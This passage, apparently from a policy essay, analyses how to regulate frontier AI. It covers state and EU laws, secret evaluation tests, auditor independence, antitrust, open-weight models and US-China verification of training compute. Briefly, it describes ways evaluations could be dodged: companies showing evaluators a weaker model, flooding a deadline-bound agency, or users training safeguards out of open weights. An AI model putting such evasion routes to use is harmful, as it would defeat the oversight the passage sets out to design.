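| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents and summarise the catastrophic risks of internal use | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
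| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None in law |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and impose fines. For a company with annual revenue of $70 billion, the maximum fine would be $2.1 billion. In the example of Alder and Birch, that fine would deter racing only if the Commission caught more than about 95% of violations, so its power to restrict a model probably matters more. The AI Act places models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations under closer supervision but doesn't prohibit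 them. Its duties mainly concern models on the European market, so they may not cover models that companies use only internally.

That doubt matters because the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI experiments had gone wrong. California's law reaches internal use through the risk summaries, but while the state can learn about a danger from these, they don't give it the power to stop the work.

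The US federal government has improvised its limits on AI models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) says that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. The government can therefore act quickly against a model, but companies can't plan around unpublished criteria, and the public can't tell whether officials have applied them consistently.

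President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, and Ya Libnan notes that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that Trump would veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto would require two-thirds of both houses.

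A federal law could also reduce protection if it replaced stricter state rules. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that states should keep full authority until Congress has enacted and implemented a strong framework. Even then, ARI would give federal law priority only in areas clearly tied to national security, such as hacking, weapons and loss of control.

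### Secret tests and access to base models

A regulator would need tests that developers haven't seen. An outside institute could write new tasks and, before testing, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them, a short code that would change if anyone edited the tasks. The institute would run the test on computers it controlled and keep the tasks secret until it retired them. When it published them, anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that it hadn't changed them after seeing the result. If a test had to run on the developer's servers, the institute should treat the tasks as exposed and use new ones next time.

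Measuring perplexity requires deeper access. Customers usually see a post-trained model's answers, while a tester needs the probabilities the base model assigns to every token of a hidden text. Nobody could get these probabilities from an ordinary product, even with a common unit such as bits per byte. The base model is also more sensitive, because it has not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests and stealing it could save a thief the cost of pretraining. Testing it in a secure room at the company, with no network connection and an inspector present, would probably be safer than sending the weights elsewhere.

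The company might still present a weaker model than its best one. A fingerprint of the weights can prove that two files are identical, but not that no better file exists. Inspectors could compare the declared training run with the company's computing records. If the company's chips performed 10²⁶ operations and the declared projects account for only half of them, the company would have to explain the rest. Embedded evaluators could also ask staff whether a better model exists. Mowshowitz reports that companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect intellectual property. The law would therefore need to list the records evaluators may see, such as training logs and internal test results, and make evaluators liable for leaking them.

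### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The FRONTIER Act would let each developer choose its licensed auditor. Suppose five auditors estimate a model's risk, with independent errors that average zero. If a company could predict their estimates and hired the auditor with the lowest one, it would on average get a figure about 1.2 standard deviations below the true risk, even though all five were honest. This bias would disappear if the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them from a levy on developers. The bill does prevent the company from revising the report before the government sees it, by requiring the auditor to send it to both at the same time.

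Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects that Anthropic's supposedly independent auditors would be friends of the company, because shared funding and personal relationships connect much of the AI safety field to it. The blog is openly hostile, and it exaggerates when it says Anthropic and its circle directly control the auditing institutions, since Amodei's plan also allows government testers. But the pool of experts is small. Christiano, for example, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and still advises the government's AI agency, though he gave his lectures in a personal capacity. A rule against auditing a company where the auditor has a recent job, investment or close family tie would exclude some of the most knowledgeable people, but it would probably still be worth having.

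Two California bills addressed the same problem. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed private certifiers, supervised by the state, whose approval would give developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help the public identify conflicts of interest, which legal protection would make more dangerous because developers would gain more from a lenient certificate.

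Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new government agency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that because there are only about five frontier developers, government could assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

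An agency also needs enough staff. Under a framework the Institute examined, CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and developers may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. A single team that spent two weeks on each would have needed eight weeks for models that arrived in about five. With such a deadline, a company could get a model through unexamined by submitting several at once. A rule that kept a model on hold until testing was finished would give companies a reason to support a larger budget for the agency.

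### Agreements between competitors

American antitrust law could prevent companies from agreeing on a limit among themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals not to build better products can look like one. A safety motive may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their profession's ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement harmed their business can recover three times their losses.

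Amodei conceded in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Companies can probably share research on monitoring with little legal risk, but an agreement to stop training at the same perplexity is much riskier. The simplest solution is for the government to set the limit, because each company would then be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals. Congress could also pass a narrow antitrust exemption that covers safety standards but not prices, customers or release dates. To keep companies from learning one another's plans, a checker could receive the exact scores and announce only whether each model was within the limit.

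### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Once thousands of people have copies, a regulator can't withdraw it, so any limit has to apply before publication. Because users can remove the model's safeguards with further training, the regulator should also test what a determined user could make of it, for instance by training it on dangerous material in a secure laboratory.

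Thresholds based on a company's size work badly here. The FRONTIER Act's audits applied only to developers that had spent billions, but a small firm could download a powerful model and spend $1 million making it better at hacking. Examining every customised model would be impractical, as Sacks argues. Regulating the release of the most capable base models, with a margin left for later improvements, would be more manageable. Most small firms could then adapt the published models freely.

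Open weights let universities study models without a company's permission and let customers keep private data on their own computers. Setting a low limit on publication to leave such a margin would restrict these uses and strengthen the companies that sell access to closed models. Regulators could ease these effects by raising the limit as defences improve, but wrongly allowing a model's weights to be published would be permanent, whereas a mistake about a closed model can usually be reversed.

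### Verification between the United States and China

Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. He welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. British prime minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Hassabis has endorsed it. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency. A hotline or a statement of principle is much easier to agree on than a limit, because neither requires a country to let inspectors see its most valuable models.

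Computing power is probably the easiest thing to verify. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so satellites can find many of them, and sales records show where some of the chips went. Inspectors could count chips at declared sites. But a small share of a large supply is enough for a secret project. If a country hid 2,000 of 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, the hidden chips would complete about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. That is more than twice the EU's threshold, though it may be well short of what the most advanced model needs. Better training methods would make the hidden chips more useful.

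Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing, since the same hardware trains models and serves customers. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen segments of it to see whether the snapshots matched. If 5% of the segments were false, repeating 60 segments would expose at least one false one with about 95% probability. The two governments would need hardware that both trusted, because each would suspect the other of hiding a spying device in it.

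A limit on capability would be harder to verify than one on computing power. To measure a Chinese model's perplexity, an American inspector would have to bring a secret text to a machine that held secret weights, and neither side would want the other to copy its secret. Researchers from both countries could start with the capable models whose weights Chinese developers already publish. A team from each country could test the same model separately and check whether their scores match before their governments base an agreement on the test.
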